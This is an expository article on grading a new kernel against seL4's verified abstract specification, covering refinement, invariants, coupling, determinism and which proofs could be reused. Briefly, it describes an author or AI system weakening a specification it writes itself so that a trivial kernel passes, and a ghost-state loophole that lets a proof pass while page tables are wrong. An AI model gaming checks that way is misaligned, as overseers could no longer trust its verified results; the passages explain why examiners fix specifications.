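# Reusing an existing verified kernel specification to grade an independently written kernel

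## What does it mean to grade a kernel against a specification?

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It has unlimited access to the hardware and divides memory and processor time among all other programs. A program requests a service from the kernel by making a *system call*, which means putting the request into the processor's registers and executing a special instruction that passes control to the kernel. Interrupts from devices and illegal memory accesses also pass control to the kernel. A fault in the kernel can undermine everything else on the machine (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*), which is the usual argument for keeping kernels small. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). A *microkernel*, which leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs,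 typically has tens of thousands.

Most kernels come with a manual in English. A few also have a *formal specification*, which states in mathematical logic what the kernel may do on each system call, interrupt or fault. The most abstract such description is the kernel's *abstract specification*. For some of these kernels, researchers have proved that the code obeys the specification. They used a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every inference in a proof against the rules of a logic. Examples include Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

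The best-known verified kernels are seL4, a microkernel from Sydney, and CertiKOS, a family of kernels from Yale. In each case, one team wrote both the specification and the code. An examiner might be able to reuse such a specification, unchanged, to grade a *candidate kernel* that somebody else, or an AI system, wrote from scratch. Whether this would work depends first on what it means for code to obey a specification.

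### Eight pages of memory

Suppose a toy kernel manages eight pages of memory, numbered 0 to 7. A page is the fixed-size block in which a kernel allocates memory. Pages 1, 4 and 6 are free. The kernel's only system call gives the caller a free page and puts the page's number in a register the caller can read. A specification can treat the free pages as a set, F = {1, 4, 6}, and require the call to return an error if F is empty, and otherwise to return any member of F and remove it from F.

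One programmer keeps the free pages as a bitmap, 01001010, in which a 1 marks a free page. The program scans up from page 0, finds page 1, clears its bit and returns it. Another programmer keeps the free pages as a linked list, 6, 1, 4. This program takes the head of the list, so it returns page 6 and keeps 1, 4. The two programs store different data and return different pages for the same request, but both obey the specification because "any" leaves the choice of page open.

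The technical name for this kind of obedience is *refinement*: every behaviour of the more concrete model is one that the more abstract model allows. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008), in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, give the definition that the seL4 proofs use. Start the specification A and the code C in the same external situation x, feed both the same sequence of events es, and collect every outcome that is visible from outside. Then C refines A when, for all x and es,

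execution(C, x, es) ⊆ execution(A, x, es)

After one call in the toy kernel, the specification allows the answers {1, 4, 6}. The bitmap program can produce only {1} and the list program only {6}, and both are subsets of the allowed answers. Bitmaps and lists do not appear in the definition.

Nobody can check the definition directly, since there are infinitely many sequences of events. The usual way round this is *forward simulation*, which reduces the question to single steps. The author of the proof chooses a *state relation* R, a formal statement of which concrete states represent which abstract ones. For the bitmap program, R pairs a set F with a bitmap when bit i is 1 exactly if page i belongs to F. For the list program, R pairs F with a list when the entries of the list are exactly the members of F. Write A(e) and C(e) for the steps, as pairs of a state before and a state after, that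 the specification and the code can take on event e. The central condition is then

∀ s, s′, t′, e:  (s, s′) ∈ R ∧ (s′, t′) ∈ C(e)  ⟹  ∃ t: (s, t) ∈ A(e) ∧ (t, t′) ∈ R

If an abstract state s matches a concrete state s′, and the code moves from s′ to t′, then the specification must have a move from s to some t that matches t′. Every initial state of the code must also match an initial state of the specification, and matching states must look identical from outside. Refinement follows from these three conditions by induction over the events.

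In the list program, the set {1, 4, 6} matches the list 6, 1, 4. The code returns 6 and moves to the list 1, 4. The specification can also return 6, which leaves {1, 4}, and that set matches the new list. In a real kernel, the specification's state differs more from the code's. seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, tokens that each name a kernel object and grant certain rights over it, and the kernel must record which capability derives from which. In the abstract specification this record is a tree. One level down, as Cock and colleagues describe, it is a doubly linked list with some extra flags, so the state relation has to define which lists represent which trees.

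The argument about the toy list has a gap. Suppose the list were 6, 1, 6. Its entries form the set {1, 6}, so the state relation holds. After the code returns 6, its list is 1, 6, but the specification's set is {1}. The step condition rightly fails, because this program would hand the same page to two callers. To close the gap, the proof needs an *invariant*, a property that holds in every reachable state and that the proof of each step relies on. Here, the invariant is that no page occurs in the list twice. The proof's author must show that it holds at the start and that every operation preserves it. If the toy kernel later gains a call for giving pages back, the author must also prove that the call never adds a page that is already on the list.

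The bitmap program needs no such invariant, since every pattern of eight bits stands for exactly one set of pages. Invariants therefore depend largely on a program's data structures, and verifying a kernel with different data structures requires finding different invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants for seL4, and every operation in the kernel had to preserve each one, including operations with no obvious connection to the data in question.

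The step condition in the seL4 proofs can include invariants on both the specification and the code. It also requires that if the code can fail at some step, for instance by crashing, the specification can fail there too. Proving that the specification never fails therefore rules out failure in the code.

### Coupling

Changing one word of the specification, so that the call must return the *lowest* free page, shrinks the allowed answers from {1, 4, 6} to {1}. The bitmap program still passes, but the list program returns 6 and fails. A different state relation cannot make it pass, because the caller can see the number. The programmer could fix the list program by having it search the whole list for the smallest entry, but presumably chose a list so that the program could quickly take the head in one step.

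The list program is no worse at handing out memory than before. The word "lowest" describes what the bitmap program happens to do. *Coupling* is the degree to which a specification fixes such choices, which belong to one implementation rather than to the service it provides. A specification with high coupling is poorly suited to grading other kernels, because good kernels that make different choices don't satisfy it.

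However, deciding what counts as coupling takes judgement. If the machine contains an old device that can reach only the low pages, and its driver relies on getting those first, then "lowest" is part of the service and the list program should fail. The logic is the same in both situations, so somebody who knows what the kernel's users need has to go through the specification and decide which clauses describe the service and which are coupling.

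A specification can also reflect a particular implementation without excluding any behaviour. Jones calls this implementation bias in *Systematic Software Development Using VDM*, a textbook on deriving programs from specifications, and illustrates it with a queue. The biased specification stores every item that ever joined the queue and a counter for how many have left, so the items a, b, c, d with the counter at 1 represent the queue b, c, d. From outside, it behaves exactly like an ordinary queue. But the book's basic proof method needs a function that recovers the specification's state from the program's state, and no function can recover the item a once the program has discarded it. Jones gives more general proof rules that work in this case. A state relation like those in the seL4 proofs also works, since it can pair one short queue with many possible histories. This kind of bias doesn't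 change the verdict, but it makes the proof more work because whoever writes it must reason about a history that the program does not keep.

### Who supplies what

Grading divides the work between an examiner, who sets the specification, and the candidate's author, who has to meet it. For the list program, the work is divided as follows.

| Part | Supplied by | In the free-page example |
|---|---|---|
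| Abstract specification | Examiner | Return any free page |
| Final theorem | Examiner | This code, on a given model of the machine, refines that specification |
| Code | Candidate | Take the head of the list |
| State relation | Candidate | The entries of the list are exactly the free pages |
| Invariants | Candidate | No page occurs twice |
| Proof | Candidate | The simulation argument, for every event |
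| Verdict | Proof checker | Accept or reject |

The examiner has to supply the machine model, which is a formal account of the C language or of the processor's instructions. If the kernel's developers supplied it, they could choose a model in which the kernel's bugs do no harm.

The candidate can safely choose the state relation and the invariants because neither appears in the final theorem, which mentions only the code, the machine, the specification and what an outsider can see. A bad choice makes the proof fail. The empty relation, under which no states match, trivially satisfies the step condition, but then the initial states do not match. A relation that matches every state with every other breaks the rule that matching states must look alike. An invariant that is too strong will be false at the start or after some operation. The seL4 project keeps the same separation in its files.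 Its *C Refinement Proof*, which deals with the C code, has the state relation in one file and the top-level refinement statement in another.

When the checker accepts a proof, the refinement holds, given the machine model. A rejection shows only that this particular proof does not work, and the kernel may still meet the specification. Showing that the kernel does not meet it takes a counterexample, such as the list program returning 6 where the specification allows only 1.

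In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use for lab work, with AI agents writing much of the proof. The result is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, which the two researchers did not have to inspect because Rocq checks them. They did have to get the top-level theorem right. It covers only power going on and off and the characters that pass through the console. For example, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the only legal output is that text or one of a stated list of errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say explicitly that the whole result depends on this theorem being meaningful. Their project differs from the grading arrangement in that they wrote the theorem themselves, for a kernel that already existed, whereas an examiner would use a theorem that predates the candidate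 kernel.

### seL4 and CertiKOS

A group at the Australian research organisation NICTA and the University of New South Wales built seL4 and completed the first proof of its C code in 2009, in Isabelle/HOL. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The first is the abstract specification, 4,900 lines that the team wrote by hand. The second is the *design specification*, 13,000 lines that a translator produces from a prototype of the kernel in the programming language Haskell. The design specification contains the data structures and algorithms that the team expected the final code to use. The third is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand using the prototype as a guide. Klein and colleagues proved that the design specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the design specification. Refinement is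 transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. By March 2026, according to Heiser, the kernel had 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proofs well over a million, though they still covered only configurations with a single processor core.

It would be natural to grade an outsider's kernel against the abstract specification at the top of that chain, since the middle describes how one team chose to build its kernel. The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows the difference. In the abstract specification as of 2009, it may pick any thread that is ready to run or let the processor idle. The design specification narrows this to one fixed policy based on priorities. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) counts only six system calls, five of which require a capability, but explains that the effective interface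 is the sum of what all the kernel's object types offer, which is much larger.

CertiKOS is a method for building verified kernels, developed in Coq by Zhong Shao's group at Yale, and the name also covers the kernels built with it. The method splits a kernel into many thin levels. Each level has a *layer interface*, which consists of an abstract state and the operations that the level offers to the one above. The team proves each level correct on top of the interface below it. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) reports several kernels built this way. The most realistic had 37 layers, took less than one person-year to develop, and could run a version of Linux as a guest. A later kernel, mC2, runs on several processor cores at once and has 6,500 lines of C and assembly. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues,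 2019) reports that its topmost interface, which specifies the system calls, takes up 450 lines of Coq. The group aims for *deep specifications*, which are precise enough that any two implementations behave the same for every client program. By that standard, "return the lowest free page" is deep but "return any free page" is not, because one implementation could return page 1 where another returns page 6, and a client program could detect the difference.

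### Why reuse a specification?

Writing a kernel specification requires understanding both kernels and formal logic, and few people do. The seL4 team worked around this shortage by having its kernel designers write Haskell. Klein and colleagues explain that working directly in the theorem prover would have meant a steep learning curve. The abstract specification took only about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the seL4-specific proof, so saved labour is a fairly weak argument for reuse.

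A better reason is that many of an old specification's mistakes have already been removed. Cock and colleagues found far more simple errors in seL4's abstract specification than in the more detailed model beneath it, because only the detailed model could be run and nobody had tested the abstract one. The proof exposed the errors, and by the end of the first stage of refinement the team had made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, some to correct bugs and some to make the proof easier. A new specification would contain similar errors, so when a candidate's proof got stuck, the examiner would not know whether to blame the kernel or the specification. If one kernel has already met the specification in full, the examiner has more reason to suspect the candidate, although coupling remains a possible explanation.

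If a new kernel refines the abstract specification, every property of the form "if this holds before the call, that holds after it" that is true of the specification is also true of the kernel's code. Any such properties that researchers have already proved of the specification need no new proof for the kernel. Klein and colleagues caution that not every security property has this form.

The strongest reason to grade a kernel against an existing specification that its author cannot edit is that the author might otherwise weaken the specification, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose the author of an allocator also writes its specification, and writes "return any free page or an error". A program that always returns an error satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The author may have added "or an error" only to get past a difficult case. An AI system that produces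 the code, specification and proof together has the same freedom at every step, and the checker can confirm only that the three agree.

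## How much of seL4's own design is written into its abstract specification?

seL4's abstract specification is a program written in Isabelle/HOL. It reads and updates variables, and at some points it can pick any member of a set, like the toy kernel's "any free page". Anyone who specifies a kernel this way has to choose variables and put operations in some order, even where the kernel's users could never tell the difference, and these choices can easily couple the specification to one kernel's design.

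The abstract specification is in L4.verified, the public repository of seL4's specifications and proofs. The specification has versions for five processor architectures and still changes. In July 2025, for example, the maintainers added a new kind of capability on Arm processors. An examiner would therefore have to pick one architecture and use the specification as it stood on one date.

### One step for each kernel entry

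The specification's top-level function is call_kernel. As Sewell (2025), in *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, sets it out, it has three parts:

1. handle_event does what the system call, fault or interrupt requires.
2. schedule chooses the thread that runs next.
3. activate_thread prepares that thread to run.

Suppose a thread calls seL4_Recv to wait for a message. The event handler looks up the capability the thread named and checks that it gives the right to receive. If a sender is already waiting, the handler copies the message across. Otherwise it marks the thread as blocked. The scheduler then picks a thread to run, which need not be the one that made the call.

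The specification treats all of this as a single step from one kernel state to another. That suits seL4, because every entry into its C code runs to an end and returns, leaving no half-finished function calls behind. It also gives a candidate some freedom. The refinement theorem compares states only between kernel entries, so the work inside an entry can happen in another order. Sewell reports a proof that copying a message and marking a thread as running can swap places, since they use different parts of the state. (Sewell's wider aim is to divide each entry into smaller steps that suit proofs about user programs.)

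Other kernel designs fit the specification less well. In Unix-like kernels such as xv6, each process has its own kernel stack and can sleep partway through a system call. Such a kernel could still meet the specification, but its state relation would have to translate every half-finished call into an abstract state. A kernel that executes system calls on several cores at once would also need a proof that overlapping calls have the same effect as some sequence of complete calls.

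### The abstract state

The state has a basic part and an extension. Until May 2025, nine basic fields came from General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Basic Data Structures* (2014), a source file cited here under the name of its copyright holder, a defence contractor. Nine more came from General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Abstract Specification Instantiations* (2014). The table marks these with an asterisk.

| Field | Contents |
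|---|---|
| kheap | The object heap, which maps addresses to kernel objects such as threads, page tables and tables of capabilities |
| cdt | The capability derivation tree, which maps each capability to its parent |
| is_original_cap | Whether a capability is the original one for its object |
| cur_thread, idle_thread | The current thread, and the thread that runs when no other can |
| machine_state | The underlying machine, including memory |
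| interrupt_irq_node, interrupt_states | Where the kernel delivers each interrupt and what the interrupt is for |
| arch_state | Data specific to one processor architecture |
| cdt_list* | The children of each capability, in order |
| scheduler_action* | A pending decision: resume the current thread, switch to a named thread, or choose afresh |
| ready_queues* | Ordered lists of threads that are ready to run |
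| ekheap* | Each thread's priority, time slice and domain (a group of threads that share a slot in a fixed timetable) |
| Four domain fields* | The timetable and the current position in it |
| work_units_completed* | A count of the work done in long operations since the kernel last looked for interrupts |

### What user programs can observe

Much of the specification describes things that programs can see and rely on. For example, one machine word describes each message a thread sends. Its lowest seven bits give the message's length, up to 120 words, the next two give the number of capabilities sent along, and a label starts at bit 12. These numbers may look arbitrary, but the layout is part of the service, because a candidate kernel with a different one would break every program compiled for seL4.

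Errors are visible too. If a thread names a capability that does not exist, the kernel reports the kind of lookup failure, with numbers that help locate it. If a call has two things wrong with it, the kernel reports only the one it checks first, which reveals the order of the checks. Probably few programs rely on that order, so an examiner who wanted to admit more kernels could reasonably accept any error that applies.

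Object sizes are a more awkward case. In seL4, a program provides the memory for kernel objects by holding a capability to a region of unused memory and asking the kernel to turn part of it into, say, a thread. The program therefore has to know how much memory a thread takes up, and the specification gives each type of object a size that is a power of two, which makes a detail of seL4's implementation part of the interface. A candidate kernel fails if its thread record needs more space than seL4's, although most programs could easily handle a larger size.

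### What only seL4's design explains

Other clauses make sense only to someone who knows seL4's internals. When the kernel needs an unused identifier for an address space, the extended specification has it take the first free entry in a table, which is a real example of a rule like "return the lowest free page".

The derivation tree contains more of the original design. The cdt field gives each capability's parent, which is enough to determine what the kernel must delete when a program *revokes* a capability (removes everything derived from it). The cdt_list field adds an order among siblings, with detailed rules for updating that order whenever the kernel inserts, moves, swaps or deletes a capability. These rules mirror seL4's own data structure, a linked list in which each capability comes directly before its descendants. In a comment, General Dynamics C4 Systems describes one of the functions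 as "replicating" a function in the Haskell model.

The scheduler_action field exists because seL4 postpones some decisions. When a message wakes a thread, seL4 may record in this field that it should switch to that thread, which avoids putting the thread in a queue. The scheduler acts on the field before the kernel entry ends, so between entries it always holds "resume the current thread". A candidate kernel that doesn't postpone these decisions can match the field by always reporting that value.

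At least one feature of the abstract specification comes from the proofs. The C code keeps the capabilities for all interrupts in a single array, but the specification gives each interrupt a separate object, because the security proofs could not be done with one object that everyone can access. A candidate kernel also has to match this arrangement, though it makes no difference to users.

### What the specification leaves open

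Even with its extension, the specification leaves most data structures and algorithms open. For instance, it requires the scheduler to use the highest-priority non-empty queue but doesn't specify how to find that queue. A candidate kernel could use a bitmap, a heap or a scan through all 256 priorities.

The specification also does not limit how long a call may take or define what is in memory after the kernel deletes an object. seL4's C code leaves the old contents in place until it reuses the space for a new object, but a candidate could wipe them immediately.

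Without the extension, the specification leaves much more open, including the order in which revocation deletes capabilities. Revocation eventually deletes them all, but the order can be observed because seL4 sometimes stops partway through.

### Preemption points

seL4 runs with interrupts switched off, which spares the proof from considering an interrupt at every instruction. But a program may have derived thousands of capabilities from one original, and an urgent interrupt cannot wait while the kernel deletes them all. Long operations therefore contain *preemption points*, places where the kernel can look for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it abandons the call in a consistent state and handles the interrupt, and the calling thread repeats the call later. In the meantime other threads can run, and they may find the job half done.

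The abstract specification has to describe these half-done states. It has a kind of capability, called a zombie, that marks a thread or capability table the kernel has only partly deleted. A zombie gives no authority, but nothing can replace it until the deletion is complete.

In the extended specification, the kernel checks for interrupts only after 100 units of work. Suppose a server has given one capability to each of 150 clients, all derived from a single original, and now revokes the original. The work counter starts at zero, each deletion counts as one unit, and an interrupt is waiting. After 100 deletions the kernel stops, and the remaining 50 clients can still call the server. The specification determines which 50, because revocation always deletes the first child in cdt_list and newly derived capabilities go to the front. The clients that got their capabilities first therefore keep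 them longest.

A candidate that deleted the oldest capabilities first would leave a different 50 clients with access. Without an interrupt, it would delete all 150 capabilities before any client ran, so the order would have no observable effect.

### Why the specification became deterministic

The first verified version of seL4 had none of these rules about order. They were added for *confidentiality*, the requirement that a program cannot learn secrets it has no access to. Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs. If two runs differ only in the secret, an observer who should not know the secret must see the same thing in both. Refinement constrains each run separately, so it can fail to preserve this property.

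The 2009 scheduler specification, for example, allows the scheduler to run any ready thread. Suppose threads A and B are both ready, and a scheduler reads a secret bit in a third thread's memory, then runs A if the bit is 0 and B if it is 1. The specification permits either choice, so this scheduler refines it, but A and B can infer the bit from which of them runs. A confidentiality proof for the loose specification therefore would not carry over to every kernel that refines it. A kernel could leak a secret through its order of revocation in the same way.

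A deterministic specification removes the problem because it permits exactly one outcome, so a refinement that produces any outcome must produce that one. The code can then depend on a secret only where the specification does, and a proof about the specification can rule out that dependence.

*Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* (Matichuk and Murray, 2012) lists three main places where seL4's abstract specification left implementation choices open: the scheduler, the order of revocation and the allocation of address-space identifiers. The specification had about 5,500 lines, and the proofs about it had around 65,000. A separate deterministic version would have duplicated 98% of the text, and the team would have had to prove and maintain a refinement between the two. Making the original deterministic was also unattractive, because results about the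 loose specification hold for any sensible scheduler and so survive changes to the scheduler's code.

Matichuk and Murray's solution was to leave gaps in a single specification. They illustrate it with an allocator much like the toy kernel, with IDs in place of pages. They add a field of unspecified type, named *more*, and a function that uses this field to narrow the choice. A guard checks that the narrowed set is non-empty and contains only free IDs. If it does not, the full set of free IDs takes its place. There are two natural ways to fill the gaps:

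- If *more* holds no information and the function returns the full set, the result is the original specification.
- If *more* is a list of the free IDs and the function returns only the head of the list, the result is deterministic. This version needs an invariant that the list has no repeats and has the same members as the set.

The guard ensures that every property of the original that does not involve *more* holds for both versions. In seL4, the idea was first applied only to revocation and address-space identifiers, which required changing about 2% of the specification and about 1,000 lines of proof. It was later applied to the scheduler. In the repository, the two versions are called the nondeterministic and the deterministic abstract specification.

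The specification therefore gives an examiner two versions to grade a kernel against. The nondeterministic version lets the candidate revoke capabilities in any order, but the candidate does not inherit confidentiality. It can inherit confidentiality under the deterministic version if it copies seL4's choices.

An examiner could also let the candidate's author fill the gaps, for instance with a rule that the oldest capability goes first. The general results would carry over, but the author would need a new proof of confidentiality. The author could not weaken the specification much this way. seL4's version of the guard is an assertion, so if the author's rule picks something outside the permitted set, the specification has no outcome for the candidate to match. At most, such a rule could allow the candidate to crash, and a proof that the specification never fails would rule that out. However,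 the existing definitions allow only two sensible versions, as noted in a source comment, so somebody would first have to generalise them.

The two versions have since moved closer together. According to L4.verified's commit history, the maintainers removed the scheduler's state from the extension on 1 May 2025. The same commit changed the file with the basic fields, so the scheduler's state presumably now belongs to every version. If so, the current nondeterministic version no longer leaves scheduling open, and an examiner who wants to permit any sensible scheduler would have to use an older version or loosen the specification by hand.

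The repository also holds sparser specifications. L4.verified's *Static Separation Kernel API* drops every system call except notifications, which are simple signals between threads, and comes with a proof that seL4, suitably configured, is equivalent to it. The project's capDL specification models which capabilities exist and who holds them, but leaves out the contents of memory. These specifications are less tied to seL4's design, but they also test much less. For example, a kernel that garbled the text of every message could still satisfy the capDL specification, because the specification ignores memory contents.

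### What the final theorem observes

Refinement compares what is visible from outside, so someone has to define what counts as visible. The seL4 proofs do this with a function, Fin, that extracts the observable part of a state. If Fin mapped every state to the same value, the theorem would be meaningless, because even a badly wrong kernel could satisfy it.

In the original theorem, the observable part consisted of the processor's registers, the memory assigned to user programs and almost nothing about the kernel's own data. Daum, Billing and Klein, in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*, replaced it with the entire abstract state. They wanted to prove facts about page tables in the abstract specification and carry them down to the code, and refinement carries down only facts about the observable part. In their version,

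Fin_A(s) = s,  Fin_H = Π_H,  Fin_C = Π_H ∘ Π_C

A stands for the abstract specification, H for the design specification and C for the C code. The *projection* Π_C converts a state of the C code into a state of the design specification, and Π_H converts that into an abstract state. Write Π for the two together. The rule that matching states must look alike then becomes

(s, s′) ∈ R ⟹ Π(s′) = s

Each state of the code can therefore match only one abstract state, which Π has to compute in full. To satisfy this theorem, a candidate kernel needs such a function from its own state. The proof still worked this way in *Abstract datatype for the executable specification* (2023), a file from Proofcraft, the company that maintains the proofs. The projection in that file rebuilds every field in the table above, including cdt_list, the ready queues and the work counter. A comment in the file describes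 basing the observable state on the abstract state as a choice.

That choice makes implementation bias more serious. Jones's biased queue specification keeps items in its state after they have left the queue. A state relation could still relate this specification to a program that discards those items. But when the whole abstract state is observable in the theorem, such a program cannot produce the required state, so it fails.

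seL4 itself did not fit at first, for three reasons:

- The abstract specification kept leftover information about deleted objects, which the code did not have. The team changed the specification to erase it.
- Some abstract states were different ways of writing the same thing. For example, {Read, Grant} and {Read} both meant read-only access to memory, because Grant has no meaning there. The team settled on one form.
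- The code had no direct record of the sizes of some objects. The team added *ghost state*, variables that exist only for the proof and cannot influence what the code does.

The change took seven to eight person-months. A candidate's author could likewise use ghost state to supply information that the real kernel does not keep.

Ghost state also creates a loophole. The original Fin needed little more than registers and user memory, which mean the same thing for any kernel on a given processor, so an examiner could define most of it. But Π depends on the candidate's data structures, and it appears in the theorem itself. An author could keep a ghost copy of the abstract state, update it exactly as the specification prescribes, and have Π return parts of that copy.

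Using a ghost copy of the page tables would be dangerous. In the theorem of Daum and colleagues, a program's access to memory depends on the page tables that Π computes. If Π took them from a ghost copy, the theorem could hold even if the tables that the processor actually reads gave one program access to another's memory. An examiner would therefore have to inspect Π, or at least write the parts of it that describe the hardware.

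Alternatively, the examiner could observe less, either by discarding sibling order and the work counter or by going back to observing only registers and user memory. Daum and colleagues considered a Fin_A that discards unimportant information from the abstract state. They decided against it, partly because it would make facts harder to transfer to the code, but an examiner has different needs.

The narrower test would still be demanding, because the newer theorem covers every possible user program. Any difference inside the kernel that can affect a program will show up in that program's registers or memory after some sequence of events. However, security results about the kernel's own data would no longer carry over directly.

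### A derivation tree with child pointers

Consider a candidate that differs from seL4 only in how it stores the derivation tree. Let U be a capability to a region of unused memory. A program creates A from U, then creates B from U, and then derives C from A. The deterministic specification puts each new child in front of its siblings, so the state is now

cdt: A ↦ U, B ↦ U, C ↦ A
cdt_list: U ↦ [B, A], A ↦ [C]

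seL4 stores this as the linked list U, B, A, C. The list has no parent pointers. To find out what descends from what, seL4 looks at the capabilities themselves and some flags. Proofcraft's projection uses the same information to find each capability's parent, and then sorts siblings by their position in the list.

In the candidate, each capability has pointers to its parent, its first child and its next sibling. U points to B as its first child, B points to A as its next sibling, and A points to C as its first child. The projection can read cdt directly from the parent pointers and get cdt_list by walking along the siblings. This is simpler than the projection for seL4's own list, since the abstract state looks more like the candidate's tree than like that list. The candidate's author can use these pointers, leave out seL4's flags and search the tree in any way that gives the right results,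 but will need different invariants and new proofs about them.

The candidate must keep siblings in the same order as seL4. New children go at the front, which is easy to implement. If the author added them at the back, the children of U would be [A, B], and the candidate would fail as soon as the program created B. A program could detect the difference only if an interrupt cut a revocation short, but the theorem requires cdt_list to match after every kernel entry. Copying a capability sometimes produces a sibling instead of a child, and the copy must then go directly after its source.

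Deletion shows the advantage of the linked list. If the program deletes A, the specification puts C in A's place, so U has the children [B, C] and revoking U will still delete C. seL4 only has to unlink A from its list, which leaves U, B, C. The candidate has to move A's children into U's list and change each child's parent pointer. If A had 10,000 children, the candidate would make 10,000 updates in a single step while interrupts waited. It would still pass, because the specification sets no time limit. A more careful author might store the parent pointer only in the last sibling, which would make deletion fast but finding a parent slower.

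Revocation has to delete the first child each time, count the same units of work as seL4 and check for interrupts after every 100 units. A candidate that checked after every 50 would fail even if its tree were correct. The nondeterministic version removes these requirements because it has no cdt_list or work counter and lets the kernel respond to an interrupt at any preemption point. The candidate would still have to record the correct parents.

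Space is a harder problem. The specification fixes the size of each slot in a capability table, and seL4 uses the slot for the capability and its two list pointers. The candidate needs at least three pointers, and probably a fourth to the previous sibling so that it can unlink a capability quickly. If these do not fit, the author has to compress them or put them in a separate table. But programs provide the memory for seL4's kernel objects, so the kernel has no memory pool from which to extend that table. The author would have to reserve the table at start-up, with room for every slot that could exist. Grading against the nondeterministic version would not help, because programs can observe how much memory a capability table uses.

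## Which seL4 proofs would a new implementation have to redo?

To pass, the kernel with child pointers needs a proof that it refines the abstract specification, and its author would like to reuse as much of seL4's proof as possible. The seL4 proofs form a stack, each of which either relates two descriptions of the kernel or establishes a property of one. The author can keep any proof whose statement involves only things that the new kernel leaves unchanged.

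Consider three candidates, all graded against the same unmodified abstract specification:

- The *C rewrite* has entirely new C code but keeps seL4's data structures and algorithms.
- The *child-pointer kernel* is also in C, but it stores the derivation tree as described above.
- The *Rust kernel* is in Rust, and its author may or may not have kept seL4's design.

The table gives the original cost of each proof, from Klein et al. (2014), and what each candidate's author could do with it.

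| Proof | Its statement mentions | Original effort | C rewrite | Child-pointer kernel | Rust kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants of the abstract specification | Abstract specification | Part of the 8 person-years below | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Design specification refines abstract specification | Both specifications | 8 person-years | Keep | Redo for the new design | Keep only if the design is seL4's |
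| C code refines design specification | Design specification and C code | 3 person-years | Redo | Redo | Redo with new tools |
| Integrity | Abstract specification | 7.4 person-months | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Confidentiality | Deterministic abstract specification | 20.4 person-months | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Abstract specification refines capDL model | Abstract specification and capDL model | 17.2 person-months | Keep | Keep | Keep |
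| Machine code refines C code | C code and machine code | 2 person-years, including the tool | Rerun the tool | Rerun the tool | Adapt the tool |

A proof about the abstract specification holds regardless of how the candidate kernel is implemented, but it applies to that kernel only once the author has proved that the kernel refines the specification.

### Proofs about the abstract specification

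In 2009, Klein and colleagues counted about 75 invariants on the abstract specification, about 80 on the design specification and none on the C code. All three candidates keep the abstract specification's invariants. The new simulation proof can assume that these hold for the abstract state, then use the state relation to derive facts about the candidate's data.

One of the most valuable groups of invariants explains why seL4 can safely reuse memory. Klein et al. give a simplified version:

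1. If a kernel object contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. If a capability to unused memory covers part of the region of another such capability, it is a descendant of that other capability.
3. If a capability points to an object inside such a region, it is a descendant of the region's capability.

So if the region's capability has no children, nothing in the region is still in use, and the kernel can reuse the memory. This argument depends on the tree, not on how the kernel stores it. seL4 tests for children by comparing pointers in its linked list, whereas the child-pointer kernel would check whether the first-child pointer is null. Its author must prove that the pointer is null exactly when the capability has no children, but can reuse the rest of the argument from seL4.

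Besides the invariants, the seL4 team proved thousands of lemmas about individual functions of the abstract specification. These lemmas help most if a candidate works through a system call in roughly the same steps. Some invariants fail temporarily during a call, for instance while the kernel updates a list. A candidate that performs the steps in a different order passes through different intermediate states, and its developer has to work out what holds in them.

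The security proofs are easier to reuse. Integrity means that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change. The integrity proof took 10,500 lines, and Klein et al. estimate that proving the same property directly about the C code would have taken about ten times the effort. They estimate that proving confidentiality directly would have taken 20 person-years or more. A new kernel that refines the deterministic specification inherits both properties without its author having to understand either proof, provided that enough of the kernel's state is observable in the examiner's theorem.

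The seL4 project describes a system's starting configuration in capDL, and a program called the initialiser creates the objects and hands out the capabilities. Klein et al. report a proof that the initialiser's design, if it runs to completion, produces the described configuration. That proof relies on the capDL model of the kernel, so the capDL refinement would make it apply equally to a system built on a new kernel that passes.

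An examiner who edits the specification so that more kernels can satisfy it may break some of the existing proofs about it. To add the new Arm capability in July 2025, seL4's maintainers updated at least seven of the eleven proof directories in the seL4 repository, including those for the invariants, access control, information flow and capDL. Making the abstract specification deterministic and repairing the proofs that depended on it took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much effort as the confidentiality proof that required the change.

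### Why the design specification is the main loss

The design specification introduces seL4's data structures into the proof. Proving that it refines the abstract specification took 8 of the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof work and about 110,000 lines of proof, compared with 55,000 lines for the proof of the C code. Including libraries and generated proofs, the total was 200,000 lines.

About 80% of the effort on that first refinement went into invariants, and 20% into matching the steps of the two models. The theorem still holds for seL4, but it does not cover the child-pointer kernel.

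Losing the design specification also makes the C proof harder. The seL4 team never proved any invariants on the C code, so when the proof about a C function depends on a list being well formed, that fact comes from the design specification. The design specification also contains assertions, for example that some object exists at the address where the kernel is about to look. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, explains that the first refinement shows these assertions never fail, so the second can assume them.

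Winwood and colleagues' main example is cteMove, which moves a capability from one slot to another. The design specification and the C code both copy the capability, clear the old slot and redirect the pointers of the two neighbours in the list, in that order. The one small difference is that the design specification checks for a null pointer on every update, while the C code omits the check for the old and new slots. The proof therefore has to show that the pointers to those slots are never null. They say most functions in the kernel have this line-by-line similarity.

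In the child-pointer kernel, the children of a capability hold its address. Moving the capability therefore means changing a pointer in each child (or only in the last child, if no other child records the parent). The design specification has no corresponding step, and none of its 80 or so invariants covers parent pointers.

The author has three ways forward:

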